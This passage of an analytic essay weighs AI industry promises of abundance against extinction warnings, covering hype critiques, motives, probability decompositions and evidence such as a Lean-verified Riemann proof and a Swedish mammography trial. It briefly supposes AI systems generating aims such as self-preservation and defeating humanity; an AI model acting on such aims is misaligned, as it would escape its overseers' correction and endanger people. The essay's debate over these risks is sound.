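When the manifesto appeared, Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for AI to slow down in science and medicine. That was a fair question about most proposed laws, but Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban on more capable general systems, which would also stop doctors from using them. Fortune also asked about the lives that AI could "just as theoretically end". An extinction warning has the same form as Andreessen's argument, since both concern deaths that depend on a system nobody has built. By his reasoning, anyone who hurried the development of a lethal AI would also be a murderer.

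Andreessen avoids that conclusion by denying that AI could decide to kill humanity. In his essay for a16z, he calls the idea a "category error", because AI is code that people own and control, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about the goals that training leaves in a system, not about AI coming alive. Andreessen answers only that AI has no goals, and he tries to establish this by definition, when it depends on how AI systems behave.

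Then he asks his opponents what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. These are good questions, but his own claim that any deceleration leads to deaths is no easier to test. If medicine improved slowly under light regulation, he could say the regulation was still too heavy, since he writes that AI can save lives "if we let it". If medicine improved quickly under strict regulation, he could say it would have improved faster without it. Rumsfeld made his claim about Iraq's weapons hard to disprove in a similar way.

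Andreessen could reply that technology has solved deadly or miserable problems and has never wiped out humanity. His manifesto cites vaccines, electric light and the Green Revolution in farming. This record is a good reason to expect AI to save some lives, but it does not show that every delay causes more deaths than it prevents. Drug trials delay new medicines, and governments introduced them after untested medicines had killed people.

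His strongest example is nuclear power, which he says the precautionary principle held back. Reactors already existed, and researchers can compare deaths from coal smoke with deaths from nuclear accidents. He could therefore estimate the harm done by caution, and his critics could check the figure.

Other promises vary in how testable they are. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane predicted in 1923 that pregnancy outside the body would be possible by 1950, and he was plainly wrong. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave even odds in 2011 that AGI would arrive by 2028, which is testable if people can agree on what counts as AGI. According to Belsunces Gonçalves, OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define it as a system that earns at least $100 billion in profits. That definition is clearly testable, but a company could meet it without curing any diseases.

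At the other extreme, Whatley and Agar describe a 2022 report in which the Future Today Institute, a consultancy, predicted that ageing would become treatable but gave no date. When someone asked the firm about its earlier reports, a spokesperson replied that it no longer kept them available. Amodei gives a period of five to ten years, but it starts only when powerful AI exists, so his forecast can't fail before then.

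The charge therefore holds against Andreessen and against undated promises, but not against every promise. A promise also has an advantage over an extinction warning, because people can watch the promise come true in stages. If AI begins to cut deaths from cancer, statisticians will see it in the death registers.

### Urgency and the powers of the state

Andreessen wants the United States to drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can". If every delay is a kind of killing, even six months of public consultation becomes hard to defend. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that AI leaders say AGI is close enough to make investment urgent, but leave the date so open that no particular year can prove them wrong. By contrast, President Bush's deadline on Iraq passed, and people could then see what was there. The objection that urgency cuts debate short clearly applies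 to this kind of promise.

But critical security scholars object to urgency mainly because governments use it to justify coercion. After 2001, governments used it to detain suspects without an ordinary trial and to watch whole populations. People who promise abundance usually want the state to do less, for example by dropping a reporting duty or approving a data centre sooner. Exempting a company from filing a safety report does not give it the power to detain anyone, so the objection about coercion does not transfer easily from security policy to the promises.

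One reply is that deregulation can be an exceptional measure too. Securitisation justifies breaking the normal rules of politics, and those rules also protect people from private power. Andreessen calls the precautionary principle "deeply immoral" and wants to jettison it "with extreme prejudice", which is stronger language than people normally use for routine legislative reform.

The reply works for some measures but not others. Trump's order of December 2025 comes close to an exceptional measure, because it put pressure on state laws that Congress had not overridden. The European Commission's plan to delay parts of the AI Act does not, because it was an ordinary legislative proposal. A parliament may be wrong to repeal a rule after open debate, but doing so does not suspend normal politics.

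Promises can also lead to more state power. In his a16z essay, Andreessen proposes using AI for "hunting terrorists", cyberdefence and biological defence. He presents this as a benefit of AI, but it would return governments to the kind of surveillance that prompted the objection.

### Who imagines the future, and who pays if it fails

In Amoore's account of homeland security, authority over the future passed partly to software designers. In AI, the people who describe the future often also sell the product. Beckert (2021), in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination*, treats this as normal in business, since firms use imagined futures to justify decisions, manage stakeholders and compete with rivals. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said more sharply that the venture capital business model should be understood "as requiring hype" (quoted in Jacobin's *Don’t Believe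 the Hype — or Doom — About AI*).

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that this gives private companies a way of governing without public accountability. One of his examples is Worldcoin, an identity and payments system for a world transformed by AI. Altman co-founded it, and his other company is building the AI. The objection that authority passes to whoever imagines the future applies at least as well here as in counter-terrorism. But Belsunces Gonçalves goes too far in attributing both the promises and the warnings to much the same anti-democratic programme, because Andreessen wants almost no new rules for AI while Yudkowsky wants an international ban.

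An important difference is that an investor who is wrong about a start-up loses their own money, whereas an official who is wrong about a threat has spent public funds and perhaps taken away someone's liberty. Andreessen calls this market discipline, and Audétat's account partly supports him. When the bold promises of gene therapy collapsed in 2000, money and enthusiasm soon fell away, whereas governments rarely drop a security measure so quickly. Audétat thinks such failed promises usually cause no serious trouble.

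However, market discipline has limits. Venture capital firms invest mostly for others, including pension funds and universities, and a large enough failure also hurts people who invested nothing. In his later book *Imagined Futures*, Beckert (2016) argues that imagined futures can throw whole economies into crisis when they do not come about. A review on the website Social Theory Applied discusses his example of the 2008 financial crisis, in which lenders had relied on expectations about house prices and borrowers' ability to repay. Many people who lost their jobs afterwards had never owned a mortgage-backed security.

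How far an AI crash would spread depends largely on borrowing. If share prices fall, shareholders lose money first, but lenders could lose money too if companies have borrowed to build data centres. A town could also be left paying for power lines to a data centre that never opened. The people who made the promise would probably face no penalty. Audétat notes that hardly anyone is held accountable for a failed technological promise, except in rare cases such as proven fraud. The best-known case is Theranos, a blood-testing company whose managers were convicted of fraud.

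### Do the promises distract from present harms?

The charge that present harms get overlooked had little support in the literature on counter-terrorism, but it is one of the most common complaints about extinction warnings. Critics say that talk of a future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "distraction argument" and reconstructs it from articles and blog posts. The paper appeared in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in March 2026.

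In their reconstruction, the first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates on policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to focus legislation on future AI.

The second premise is that these effects, if they occur, distract people from the real harms of today's AI. The conclusion follows if both premises are true.

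Swoboda and colleagues find the argument "largely unsupported". They see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the investment boom, and consider the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. Executives had power over policy long before this debate, and scientists and campaigners signed the 2023 statement on extinction alongside them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed the 2024 bill on catastrophic harms, the opposite of what the argument implies. They also deny that attention is a fixed quantity, since concern about one risk of AI can increase interest in others.

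Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but its examples are easy to check. They show that politicians have not forgotten present harms, though not how much more politicians would have done if nobody had talked about extinction, which is hard to establish. The paper also concedes that there may be trade-offs. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean up the training data, while one worried about extinction might think this does little good.

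The first premise fits the promises better than it fits the warnings. Promises of abundance are meant to attract investment, and many of the best-known come from executives and investors, including Altman, Amodei and Andreessen. These promises are about future systems, and ministers in Washington and London have used them to support new policies.

The second premise is as doubtful as before. Whatley and Agar write that every dollar spent on ending ageing or creating superintelligence is a dollar not spent on education or public health, but the same is true of a dollar spent on anything else. An investor who sold shares in AI companies would probably buy other shares rather than fund education or public health. Salvaggio (2025), in *Future Fatigue*, argues that both utopian and dystopian stories about AI can displace work on immediate harms, but he doesn't show how much work they have displaced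 or which kind displaces more. Public budgets are a better place to look for displacement, because a government that pays for twenty times more computing power has less money for other things.

The clearest evidence is a direct conflict between a promise and a law, as when the Trump administration invoked American dominance to oppose Colorado's protections from AI discrimination. That conflict is visible without measuring public attention. Whatley and Agar describe a second case from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting body, was relying on AI to replace tens of thousands of federal employees and contractors. If the software falls short, the people who depend on those workers' services will be worse off. Neither case proves that promises distract people in general, but both show how a claim about the future can threaten protections or services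 that people have now.

### When a promise helps to make itself true

Critics of the Iraq war complained that acting on an imagined threat had created new dangers. With a promise, bringing about the imagined future is the aim. Van Lente's AKZO managers protected their project because they wanted the product, and if investors fund the research that produces an AI system because they believe in it, they will feel vindicated. So an effect that critics held against security policy seems at first to count in a promise's favor.

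The praise is premature, because investment can help a company build the technology without bringing the public the promised benefits. Money can buy chips and data centres, but cheaper medicine also needs clinical trials, hospitals that adopt the results and someone to pay for patients who can't. Altman's forecast of abundance is also conditional on "good governance", which investors cannot supply.

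The same spending could also bring about what the other side fears. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, investors who hope to cure cancer are paying for the system that could kill everyone. A frightening vision of a technology can also encourage its development. Audétat gives the example of H. G. Wells's 1914 novel about a world war fought with atomic bombs. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in the early 1930s, and according to Audétat it encouraged him to continue his work and to warn that the bomb had to be built before the Nazis could build one.

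## Do the promises and the warnings rest on the same assumption?

Like Szilard, Tim Berners-Lee drew encouragement from a frightening story. He invented the World Wide Web and later said he had been inspired by Arthur C. Clarke's early-1960s story about a worldwide telephone network that becomes conscious and wipes out humanity. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, opens Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* with this episode because he suspects that people who predict paradise and people who predict ruin are helping to sell the same technology. New Lines Magazine made a similar point in a 2023 headline, *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, several commentators used this idea to answer the extinction warnings.

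The science writer Adam Becker, whom Johnson quotes, says that those who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as those who expect it to solve every problem. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna put it more bluntly: "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Doomers are people who fear AI, and boosters are people who promote it. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour calls malevolent superintelligence the "dark obverse" of the singularity, the imagined moment when AI begins to improve itself faster than people can follow. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry for setting the terms of the debate and journalists for rarely asking where its claims come from.

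The campaign group AlgorithmWatch makes the most careful version of this case in its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. In it, Müller and Spielkamp object that optimists and pessimists alike treat superintelligence as inevitable. They argue that people then debate how to align it with human values and stop asking which AI systems they want and who should build them.

These critics claim that the promises and the warnings both assume superintelligence is coming, and that both serve the companies. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because two groups can share an assumption without serving the same interests.

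### Halving the odds of superintelligence

Let S be the arrival of superintelligence. If both extreme outcomes depend on it, then:

P(utopia) = P(S) × P(good given S)

P(extinction) = P(S) × P(bad given S)

Suppose that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving, and that if it arrives, there is a 60% chance of utopia, a 10% chance of extinction, and a 30% chance of neither. Utopia then has a probability of 18% and extinction 3%. If a critic persuades us that superintelligence has only a 15% chance of arriving, both probabilities halve, to 9% and 1.5%, and utopia is still six times as likely as extinction.

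Doubt about S therefore weakens both claims. An investor who dismisses warnings of extinction because they consider superintelligence science fiction can't consistently count on superintelligence to end ageing. To accept the promise but reject the warning, the investor needs an argument about what happens after S.

People who expect superintelligence disagree most about whether the outcome would be good or bad. According to Sigal Samuel's article *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Yudkowsky puts the probability of doom at 99.5 percent and Soares puts it above 95 percent. If we use Yudkowsky's figure as the probability of a bad outcome given superintelligence, and keep the probability of superintelligence at 0.3, then extinction has a probability of almost 0.3 and utopia has a probability of at most 0.0015. An optimist could agree with him about how likely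 superintelligence is and still think utopia is more than a hundred times as likely as he does.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not think that superintelligence is inevitable. Their book's title begins with "if", and they want a ban to push the probability of superintelligence towards zero. Müller and Spielkamp's complaint about destiny applies better to Altman, who wrote that the takeoff had already started. Belsunces Gonçalves argues, more defensibly, that when people hear only stories of salvation and apocalypse, AGI looks urgent and unavoidable to them whether or not anyone can build it.

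Some critics deny S. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, that general AI is an illusion that distorts digital governance. Superintelligence would have to be more capable than general AI, so if he is right, P(S) and both products are zero. His university, Georgia Tech, presents the research as a reply to fears that AI will wipe out humanity, but it applies equally to Altman's forecast of abundance.

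Mueller also says that computer scientists "often aren't good judges of the social and political implications of technology". This should make readers wary of Amodei's forecasts for medicine as well as Hubinger's estimate of extinction. But whether a machine can outperform people at nearly all intellectual work is largely a technical question, and computer scientists have relevant expertise on it.

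The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a narrower denial in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, where he says that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot create superintelligence. In a companion essay, he explains that agents built on language models are too uneven and limited to get there on their own. This rules out one route to S and leaves others open. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) called the superintelligence thesis, as of November 2025, a "speculative hypothesis" amplified by a financial bubble. If either doubt holds up, both the promise and the warning become less likely.

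Seymour's main technical objection is that AI has no goals of its own, a view he shares with Andreessen. He likens a language model to a thermostat. In his view, researchers who speak of a model's goals are describing a regular pattern in its output, and people who warn of extinction treat that pattern as a cause that could generate new aims, such as self-preservation. This is mostly an argument about P(bad given S). Taken alone, it would make the promise look better compared with the warning, which is not what Seymour wants.

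Seymour's point about inner life may also count against the promises. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees whether or not it has an inner life, and Amodei's promised system would also have to steer towards a result, getting past obstacles as it works alone on a task for days or weeks. If AI can't do that, it can't run a research programme in biology either. If it can, the important question is which result it steers towards, and Seymour's point doesn't settle that.

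The decomposition also has weaknesses. Müller and Spielkamp warn of "false precision", since the probabilities people attach to AGI are personal judgements about something unprecedented, unlike the frequencies of a coin toss. The figures above are invented, and the argument depends only on their structure. But that structure assumes that the conditional probabilities stay the same when P(S) changes, and they might not. If superintelligence turned out to be harder to build, researchers would have more time to make it safe, so P(good given S) could rise as P(S) fell.

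The two sides may also be assuming different levels of AI capability. Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that can defeat humanity as a whole, which is harder to build. Someone could consistently expect the first system and doubt the second, but would then have to explain why progress should stop between the two.

### Benefits and harms that need no superintelligence

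The two formulas also leave out every good or bad result that AI could produce without S. For the promise, the full version is:

P(utopia) = P(S) × P(good given S) + P(no S) × P(good given no S)

Suppose that ordinary AI and laboratory work have a 0.05 chance of ending most disease by themselves. With P(S) at 0.3, the total is 0.18 + 0.035, or 0.215. Halving P(S) now lowers the total by less than 40 percent, to about 0.13. The second term is larger for more modest promises, and a claim that AI will help radiologists or speed up paperwork hardly depends on S.

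Some harms don't require superintelligence either. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers took an AI system designed to find medicines and had it generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The same existing tool supported both a modest promise and a modest warning, neither of which depended on superintelligence. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* argues that AI risks many kinds of catastrophe whether or not it causes extinction. Newport thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, but he also thinks pursuing it does damage.

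Advocates can take advantage of this by switching between the modest claim and the extreme one. In January 2025 Masayoshi Son, the head of the investment company SoftBank, spoke at President Trump's launch of Stargate, a plan to build AI infrastructure. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes him as saying that AGI was coming "very, very soon", that superintelligence would follow and solve problems nobody had thought could be solved, and that this was "the beginning of our golden age". Data centres can pay for themselves by running office software. An advocate who has raised money by promising a golden age can then cite the office software as evidence, although it supports only a much smaller claim.

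The warnings have the same weakness. Swoboda and colleagues found that writers on AI use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably, and they give examples from both camps, including an article by Bengio. A chemical attack that kills 10,000 people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. Anyone who cites such a danger as proof of an extinction risk still has to explain how it could kill everyone.

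### The promise inside some warnings

Some warnings depend on the promise of a good future, because existential risk includes the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) show why Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined it so broadly. They imagine a totalitarian regime that nobody can overthrow, which lasts for thousands of years until a volcanic eruption wipes out humanity. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage by taking power.

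They then point out that potential comes in degrees, since people might have a slight chance of escaping such a regime, so they define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of a future worth 100 units and otherwise gets nothing, so the expected value is 10. An event that cuts the chance to 1 percent is an existential catastrophe. One that raises it to 90 percent is an existential eucatastrophe, named after Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope," which the philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes as the natural inverse of existential risk.

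Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice that Bostrom's definition of existential risk has an odd consequence: because it compares humanity with the best it could become, failing to reach a splendid future is itself an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on advanced AI might count as one even if it kept everyone alive. By this definition, even Andreessen could call a slowdown an existential risk.

Becker's case has some support. In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (2025), a review of Becker's book, the political scientist Henry Farrell notes that Yudkowsky's own hopes for humanity include "perfect health, immortality" and a future in which mansions with robot servants are the least anyone should imagine. Yudkowsky, the best-known person warning of doom, wants much the same things as AI's boosters. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council finds a religious pattern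 in such stories, in which upheaval must come before a new Eden.

Yet an extinction warning depends on a claim about utopia only if it counts the loss of that utopia as part of the harm. The one-sentence statement of 2023 mentions only extinction, and a person who expects nothing better than the present can still object to the deaths of eight billion people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend saying "extinction risk" when that is what one means.

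### Who gains from a warning?

The second claim, that both stories serve the companies, has a plausible mechanism. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies with enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful products, and that nothing sounds more powerful than something that could end civilisation. Seymour uses the historian Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, adds that such stories bring publicity and impress investors. He sees a greater threat in what the companies do to the environment.

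Regulation is another motive. Critics quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) say that OpenAI and Anthropic want rules that only dominant companies can cope with. Müller and Spielkamp think that distant dangers suit the industry because they cost it nothing now. In their view, either AI stays under control and profits continue, or everyone is dead and profits no longer matter.

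In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI executives with the American cigarette makers who decided in 1953 to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives instead advertise a danger for which there is little evidence, so that discrimination and deepfakes look small beside it. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023 and that none of them observed it.

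That is good evidence of hypocrisy, or of companies that would stop only if their rivals did. It is weaker evidence of a plan, and Kayser-Bril has no document that shows one, as the tobacco industry's records did. He suggests it is more likely that executives noticed the story worked and kept telling it. Swoboda and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison with tobacco. They argue that tobacco and energy companies played down their risks because admitting them invited regulation, so talking up extinction would be a dangerous way for an AI company to avoid it.

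What other executives have said also fits poorly with the idea that the warnings are a sales strategy. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of a takeover overhyped in 2018, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about AGI. All three ran or had founded companies with large AI businesses. In 2024, according to Swoboda and colleagues, whistleblowers complained to the American financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted frightening publicity would have had little reason to use such agreements.

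Serazio and Seymour avoid part of this difficulty because they don't accuse the people who issue warnings of lying. Seymour believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Serazio says the warnings help to sell AI "intentional or not". But their claim is about the effects of warnings, so it needs evidence that warnings persuaded someone to invest or subscribe. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI, but the themes he reports are empowerment and efficiency. Amazon did make a Super Bowl advertisement in which its assistant Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, but it was joking about the fear of AI, not endorsing it.

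Funding for generative AI rose while the extinction debate grew. Swoboda and colleagues cite a nearly eightfold increase from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But ChatGPT's success came in the same period. To separate its effect from that of the warnings, someone would need to ask investors why they invested, or compare companies that warned of extinction with similar companies that did not.

One commercial effect of fear is easier to trace. According to Seymour, the fear that AI could wipe out humanity was part of the justification for founding OpenAI in 2015 to compete with DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, adds that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder and that Altman has credited him as a critical influence. Yudkowsky's warnings helped to create companies he now wants to stop. This supports Becker's view of consequences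 but weakens the idea of a shared purpose.

The commercial argument is weakest against people who gain nothing from AI sales. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and Coxon resigned too. Many who signed the 2023 statement were academics or campaigners, and Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban the product, which people trying to sell it would be unlikely to want. These people may have other interests. Former employees may still own shares, and Bender and Hanna say that some signatories want funding for their own research centres. They name Malo Bourgon, who runs the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work. An institute that depends on donations from worried people has a motive to exaggerate danger, but that motive is different from wanting to sell chatbots and does not make the institute part of the AI industry.

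### What a motive can show

Even if all these motives are real, they don't make the warnings false. A man who sells smoke alarms has every reason to say that houses burn down, and he is still right that they do. But his motive affects how much we learn from hearing him say it.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a warning should change the estimated chance that a danger is real. Suppose that chance starts at 10 percent, which is odds of one to nine. If a speaker would be just as likely to issue the warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning carries no information, and the chance stays at 10 percent rather than falling. If another speaker is three times as likely to give the warning when the danger is real as when it is not, the odds rise to three to nine, and the chance becomes 25 percent. A commercial motive can make someone's testimony worthless as evidence, but it does not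 weaken the other evidence.

Promises deserve the same treatment. Son was announcing an investment when he spoke of a golden age, and Andreessen's firm puts money into AI companies. Each would probably have said much the same whether or not abundance was coming, so their statements are weak evidence for it, though this doesn't show that abundance is impossible. Ten engineers at one company, whether enthusiastic or frightened, don't count as ten independent witnesses if they read the same books and persuade one another.

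People who dismiss only one side's testimony on these grounds need to explain why. One possible reason is that praising your own product is normal, while warning against it usually harms your interests, which would make the warnings more credible than the promises. Serazio denies that the warnings harm the people who make them. If he is right, the two are equally credible in this respect, and he has given no reason to trust the promises more.

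Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that almost every version of the AI companies' pitch sounds suspicious. If they tell people AI will transform their lives, many doubt it because of their own experience. If they warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics accuse them of hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". If they had kept quiet about a danger they believed in, critics could have accused them of a cover-up. If critics treat every statement as salesmanship, their theory can be tested only against conduct, such as whether a company gives up revenue to reduce the danger it describes.

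### What "hype" leaves out

Some left-wing writers who distrust the AI industry think "hype" is the wrong complaint. Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, define hype as a false promise that an AI tool can do something or soon will, so calling something hype is a technical claim about what works. They criticise "declaring AI doomerism advertising", among other habits, and argue that if all the hype vanished tomorrow, hardly any of the problems would disappear.

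One of Blix and Glimmer's examples is the US State Department's "Catch and Revoke" programme, which uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of people whose speech the government dislikes. The software will certainly flag the wrong people, but Blix and Glimmer argue that this hardly hinders a government that wants more deportations and less dissent, since anyone who might be flagged has a reason to keep quiet. They infer the government's aims from its conduct, and readers may dispute the inference. Even if they are wrong about those aims, they are right that we can't tell why officials use the software or whom it harms just from knowing that it is inaccurate.

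One risk of arguing that the promises and the warnings are both exaggerated is that readers may conclude they can ignore AI itself. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* complains of this, saying that the left has come to treat AI as something to hate, mock and ignore all at once.

Blix and Glimmer's best example is wages. When a company says that AI will soon replace paralegals, Bender and Hanna treat the claim as advertising. Blix and Glimmer reply that it is advertising to employers but also a threat to paralegals. The software could replace paralegals without doing the work as well, because customers often accept lower quality at a lower price, as they did with cheap furniture and fast fashion. A paralegal who believes she is replaceable may settle for less pay this year, even if the software is never able to do her job.

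## How much evidence is there for the promised benefits?

AI has to work to deliver promised benefits such as cures for diseases, whereas a paralegal can lose pay because of software that never learns to do her job. By December 2026, AI had delivered part of what its promoters promise in mathematics, cancer screening and programming. Other promises are still being tested. Drugs designed with AI are in clinical trials, and economists are looking for AI's effect in national statistics. Nobody yet has a test for the largest promises, such as a lifespan of 150 years or goods as cheap as pencils.

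### Seventeen million lines of proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the conjecture for more than 150 years, so the result went well beyond doing a routine task faster.

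The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No person could read it all, but a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that it proved the hypothesis as experts had already written it down, and not an easier statement with the same name. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then found the logic valid. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a further check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

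Mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they are still working out how the proof works. Rubinstein is writing a guide for them with help from three AI systems. The second version ran to 265 pages and still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright.

The result is strong evidence for part of Amodei's promise. His definition of powerful AI includes the ability to prove unsolved theorems, and an AI has now proved one. But mathematics is an unusually favourable field for AI, because a computer can check a proof within a day, with no need to grow cells or risk patients' health.

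### An enzyme system with no known function

Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) had announced a discovery in biology and presented it as Claude's own work, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 agents, copies of the model that each work independently, had searched a DNA database for 21 hours.

Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. The repeats look like part of CRISPR. When human scientists infected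 bacteria with one of these viruses, the repeats produced distinct short RNA molecules, so they probably have a function, but nobody knows what it is. Nobody has shown that ART can edit a gene.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) called the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery mostly on its own, but how independently it worked is disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had kept drafts of his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen in a private Claude account, told CNN that ART was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished work. *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (Perfil, 2026) reported that researchers said they had been studying these structures since 2022.

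Rodríguez Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thinks it more plausible that people supplied more knowledge and direction than the company's account suggests. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Outsiders cannot settle the matter until they can compare his drafts with the agents' reports. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin noted that four of the six people who wrote Anthropic's paper are senior molecular biologists, and said such systems are good at "grunt work" when experts organise it.

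Even if Claude found ART without any help, the discovery is much weaker evidence of a benefit than the Riemann proof, because the proof answered its question, while ART is only a promising place to look. Recul quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who says that most of the work lies between finding an interesting pattern and having useful knowledge.

### What a trial of 106,000 women found

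The best evidence for AI's benefits in medicine comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. With it, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans into those needing one radiologist and those needing two.

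Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, screening correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, cites an earlier analysis of the trial in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while their reading workload fell by 44 percent. The difference in detection rates amounts to about 74 extra cancers found at screening among the roughly 53,000 women in the AI group.

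The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between one screening and the next. These matter because a program could raise its detection rate by finding harmless tumours while still missing dangerous ones. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to show that the rate was at most 20 percent higher with AI, and it met that goal, since the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18. But the interval also includes 1, so the data are compatible with no difference. The cancer news site ecancer nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

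Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient, or deaths from breast cancer. Saving radiologists' time is a real benefit even if the program does not reduce deaths, but longer follow-up is needed to show whether it saves lives.

Other medical uses have had mixed results. In a trial with 685 patients, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. But a before-and-after study found that doctors' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent after they had got used to its help. In another trial, doctors scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and 74 percent without it. The model alone scored 92 percent. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the gap between its score and the doctors' is a reason not to infer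 benefits to patients from an AI system's test results.

### Drugs that AI helped to design

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One early candidate was dropped in Phase 1, which tests safety in a small group, and another failed in Phase 2a, an early test of whether a drug works.

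Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is the closest to approval. In June it beat a rival pill from Bristol Myers Squibb in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum, 2026, *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1*).

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is debatable. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and drug makers have not agreed on how much AI a drug's discovery must involve to earn the label. The drug also targets the same protein as the rival pill. Approval would show that these methods can produce a better medicine of a familiar kind, but not that they can end a disease.

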